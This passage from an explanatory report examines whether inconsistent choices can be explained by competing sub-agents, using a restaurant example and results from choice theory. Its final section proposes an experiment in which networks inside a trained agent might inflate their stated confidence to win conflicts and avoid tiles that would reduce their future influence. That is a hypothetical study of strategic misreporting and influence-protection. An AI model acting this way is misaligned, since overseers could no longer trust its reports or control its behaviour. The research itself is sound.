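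Ambrus and Rozen count irregular choices, which are violations of the independence condition. The number of irregular choices that a given rule is guaranteed to explain rises in proportion to the number of selves. In the working-paper version (2008), they add an assumption about the scale of the utilities and show that, apart from exceptional cases, explaining each irregular choice takes at most five selves.

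To see how such a rule can work, suppose Nora has one sub-agent that cares about pleasure and one that cares about thrift, and that their utilities are on the same scale.

| Dish | Pleasure | Thrift |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 5 | 0 |
| Chicken | 4 | 2 |
| Frog's legs | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each sub-agent's weight is the gap between the scores it gives its best and worst dishes on the menu, so that the one with more at stake has more influence. With only steak and chicken on offer, pleasure has a weight of 1 and thrift has a weight of 2. Steak scores 1 × 5 + 2 × 0 = 5 and chicken scores 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, so Nora orders chicken. Adding frog's legs to the menu raises pleasure's weight to 5 and leaves thrift's at 2. Steak now scores 25, chicken 24 and frog's legs 2, so she orders steak.

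This is one way to specify how context sets each preference's confidence, as the 2026 proposal suggests. Neither sub-agent's preferences have changed, and the rule also predicts what Nora would order from the other two pairs. But if she ordered something else, we could add a third sub-agent to explain it, and we could keep adding sub-agents each time a prediction failed.

### Sub-agents that anticipate one another

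Strategic sub-agents need not leave a recognisable pattern in behaviour, as Bossert and Sprumont (2013) prove in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*. They consider games in which players move in turn, each foreseeing how the later players will respond. For every choice function, they show that there is such a game whose players have fixed preferences and whose outcome matches the choice from every menu.

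The game they give for the restaurant pattern has three players. We can read it as one sub-agent choosing which of two others should order for Nora.

- The delegating sub-agent ranks chicken first, then steak, then frog's legs.
- Candidate A ranks frog's legs first, then chicken, then steak.
- Candidate B ranks steak first, then chicken, then frog's legs.

When all three dishes are available, A would order frog's legs and B would order steak, so the delegating sub-agent chooses B. When frog's legs are not available, A would order chicken instead, so the delegating sub-agent chooses A. This resembles one of the decision rules Ngo lists for coalitions, in which one sub-agent chooses another to delegate to.

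Li and Tang (2017), in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extend the result to choices that vary at random. Inconsistent behaviour therefore can't refute the claim that strategic sub-agents produced it, as long as we can freely invent players and rearrange their moves. Bossert and Sprumont contrast their result with earlier work that restricts the game. Some choice functions become impossible if, for example, each option can appear at only one end point.

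### What a theory has to fix in advance

The restaurant example is small enough that we can count the ways of choosing that different theories rule out. Three dishes make three menus of two and one menu of three, so Nora could choose in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. These 24 choice functions fall into four patterns of six.

- *Regular*: one ranking explains everything.
- *Circular*: each dish wins one pair and loses one.
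- *Second-best*: the pairs give a clear ranking, but Nora takes the second dish in that ranking from the full menu, as in the example.
- *Worst*: the pairs give a clear ranking, but she takes the last dish in it from the full menu.

| Explanation | Patterns allowed | Choice functions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with one ranking | Regular | 6 |
| A committee votes on every menu | Regular | 6 |
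| One sub-agent makes a shortlist, another picks from it | Regular, circular | 12 |
| One sub-agent strikes out its worst dish, another picks from the rest | Regular, second-best | 12 |
| Either of two sub-agents may govern any menu | All | 24 |
| One agent overlooks some dishes | All | 24 |

The committee comes from *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022). Every member votes on every menu, and an option succeeds if more than a fixed share of members select it. Whatever the share, such a committee can't select steak from the full menu and then reject it when only steak and chicken are left. The theory is therefore testable even though it sets no limit on the number of members. But if the committee always settles on one dish, its choices look exactly like those of one agent with one ranking, so passing the test would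 give us no reason to believe in the committee.

In shortlisting, a model from Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti (2007), one sub-agent removes any dish that is worse, by that sub-agent's standard, than another dish on the menu, and a second sub-agent picks from what remains. This model can't produce Nora's reversal. Chicken wins both of its pairs, so the first sub-agent won't remove it from the full menu, and the second will choose it over any other dish that remains.

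The fourth row of the table simplifies a model from Borah and Garg (2021), in *Self Control and Behavioral Choices*, in which a person's "should-self" eliminates the options it ranks lowest and her "want-self" picks from the rest. Suppose Nora's should-self ranks chicken first, then steak, then frog's legs, and always strikes out exactly one dish. Her want-self likes steak best. If the menu is chicken and steak, her should-self strikes out steak and she gets chicken. Adding frog's legs to the menu makes it strike those out instead, so she gets steak. The model would fail if she ever chose frog's legs from the full menu after rejecting them when paired with chicken and when paired with steak.

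The last row shows that the objection also applies to a single agent whose attention shifts. Suppose Nora likes steak best but notices it only when the unusual dish makes her read the whole menu. If we can decide afterwards what she noticed, we can explain any choice she makes in this example. For the same reason, Dietrich and List had to limit which properties can be motivationally salient.

The picture of competing sub-agents can be tested only if a researcher fixes their number, their goals or the rule that sets their weights before looking at the choices. Fixing one of these is sometimes enough, as with the voting committee. For the rules that Ambrus and Rozen studied, the researcher typically has to limit the number of sub-agents as well as fix the rule.

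In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) tested shortlisting and limited attention on real choices from sets of four and five options. Most people's choices fitted a single ranking perfectly. Among the others, limited attention explained more people than shortlisting did, but it also fitted more of the simulated random choices. A fair comparison has to allow for this. For example, a model that fits 90 per cent of people and 85 per cent of random data would fit people better by only 5 percentage points, whereas one that fits 70 per cent of people and 10 per cent of random data would fit them better by 60.

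Even a perfect fit may leave the sub-agents' goals unknown. For one circular pattern with three options, Akgün and Gerasimou found 12 different pairs of criteria with which shortlisting would explain the pattern. In the data with five options, they often had to discard hundreds of thousands of explanations that fitted a person's choices perfectly, because other perfect fits stayed closer to ordinary rational choice.

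More data may not help much either. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that any general test of the independence condition for random choices that is reliable in the worst case needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of options. To illustrate the difficulty, five options make 26 menus of two or more, and 20 options make more than a million. Tests become much more practical when researchers look for violations only in a few menus chosen beforehand.

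### Where the three views disagree

Since choices alone reveal so little, we need evidence about how the parts of an agent work. *Why Subagents?* describes a hypothetical AI that analyses a scan of every connection in a human brain and finds either one general-purpose optimiser or several that negotiate. Nobody can do this yet, so a more practical approach is to look for strategic behaviour. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports Ngo's suggestion that a part counts as a sub-agent only if it responds strategically to its situation in the wider world to advance its own purposes.

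The table below and the two experiments after it are this report's own inferences from the three views, and supporters of those views might draw different ones.

| Observation | Rival sub-agents | Coalition | No sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event threatens a preference's future influence but doesn't conflict with it now | The person avoids the event without planning to | The person avoids it unless an agreement protects that influence | The person goes, unless similar events were unpleasant |
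| Overstating confidence would give a preference more power over an active rival | Stated confidence rises | It stays accurate if the agreed rule makes honesty pay | It doesn't depend on what exaggeration would gain |
| A preference loses a conflict | It pursues compensation whether or not its rivals object | The winner gives way later, as agreed | Any remaining urge lasts until something satisfies or weakens it |

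Compensation is the weakest of these tests, because the earlier model of rising and falling tendencies also produces it. The coalition view more distinctively predicts that the winning preference will give way in a later conflict even if the losing one is no longer especially strong. But to test this, we would have to know the terms of the agreement beforehand, or we could count any later concession as part of it.

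Stated confidence is easier to study in artificial agents, where researchers can change the reward for exaggerating it. In people, avoidance is more promising to study, if we can distinguish it from deliberate planning and ordinary dislike.

### An experiment with vegetarians

Researchers could recruit committed vegetarians who say they are happy to hear arguments against their diet. Each would agree to be randomly assigned to one of two paid online sessions, either a talk by a persuasive former vegetarian or a film about slaughterhouses. A pilot study with other vegetarians would match the sessions for how unpleasant people expect them to be.

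Both sessions concern meat and may be uncomfortable, but the talk is likely to weaken the preference for avoiding meat and the film is likely to strengthen it. After learning which session they have, people can cancel with one click and still receive the full payment, so anyone who wants to protect their principles can do so openly. The main measure is how many people confirm they are coming and then forget, arrive too late or double-book.

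People should miss the talk more often than the film if a sub-agent is protecting its influence, but miss both equally often if they are only avoiding discomfort. If the true rates of missed sessions were 30 per cent for the talk and 20 per cent for the film, a study with about 290 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

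Some people might secretly plan to stay away but feel embarrassed to cancel. The researchers could check by letting half of each group cancel anonymously. If the difference disappeared among the people given that option, deliberate planning would be the better explanation. The experiment wouldn't show whether the preferences are rivals or a coalition, because members of a coalition without a suitable agreement would have the same reason to protect themselves as rivals would.

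### An experiment with a trained agent

Researchers could look for strategic behaviour inside the modular agent of Dulberg and colleagues, in which a program adds up the networks' values for each move. They could let each network also output a confidence between 0 and 10, by which the program would multiply that network's values. For example, the food network might value moving right at 2 and the water network might value moving left at 3, with each valuing the other move at 0. If both networks output a confidence of 1, the agent goes left. If the food network raises its confidence to 2, right wins by 4 to 3. If the water network then also raises its confidence to 2, left wins by 6 to 4.

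Researchers could train the announcements in three ways.

1. Each network learns from the reward for its own need. This creates rivals, whose announcements should climb towards 10 when their needs conflict.

2. Each network learns from its own reward but also pays for any loss that its announcement causes the others. In the example, food would pay 3 to gain 2, so exaggeration wouldn't be worthwhile. This is closer to a coalition with an incentive-compatible rule.

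3. All the networks learn from the agent's overall reward. If one still raised its announcement whenever a rival became urgent, at the agent's expense, then competition for power could arise without anyone building it in.

A further test would add coloured tiles to the grid. Stepping on a tile would reduce one network's confidence for the next 500 steps but have no immediate effect on any need. The tile's colour would show which network it affects, and a number on it would give the size of the reduction. Researchers can inspect each network's values, unlike Bob's preferences, so they could check whether the food network gives a low value to stepping on tiles that would reduce its confidence.

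The food network might have learned only that certain tiles lead to hunger. To find out, the researchers would leave some combinations of colour, number and urgent rival out of training and use them in the test. A network that keeps track of its influence should avoid a new combination only when the reduction would make it lose a conflict that matters for food. If it avoids every tile that resembles one followed by hunger, a learned aversion explains its behaviour without a sub-agent.
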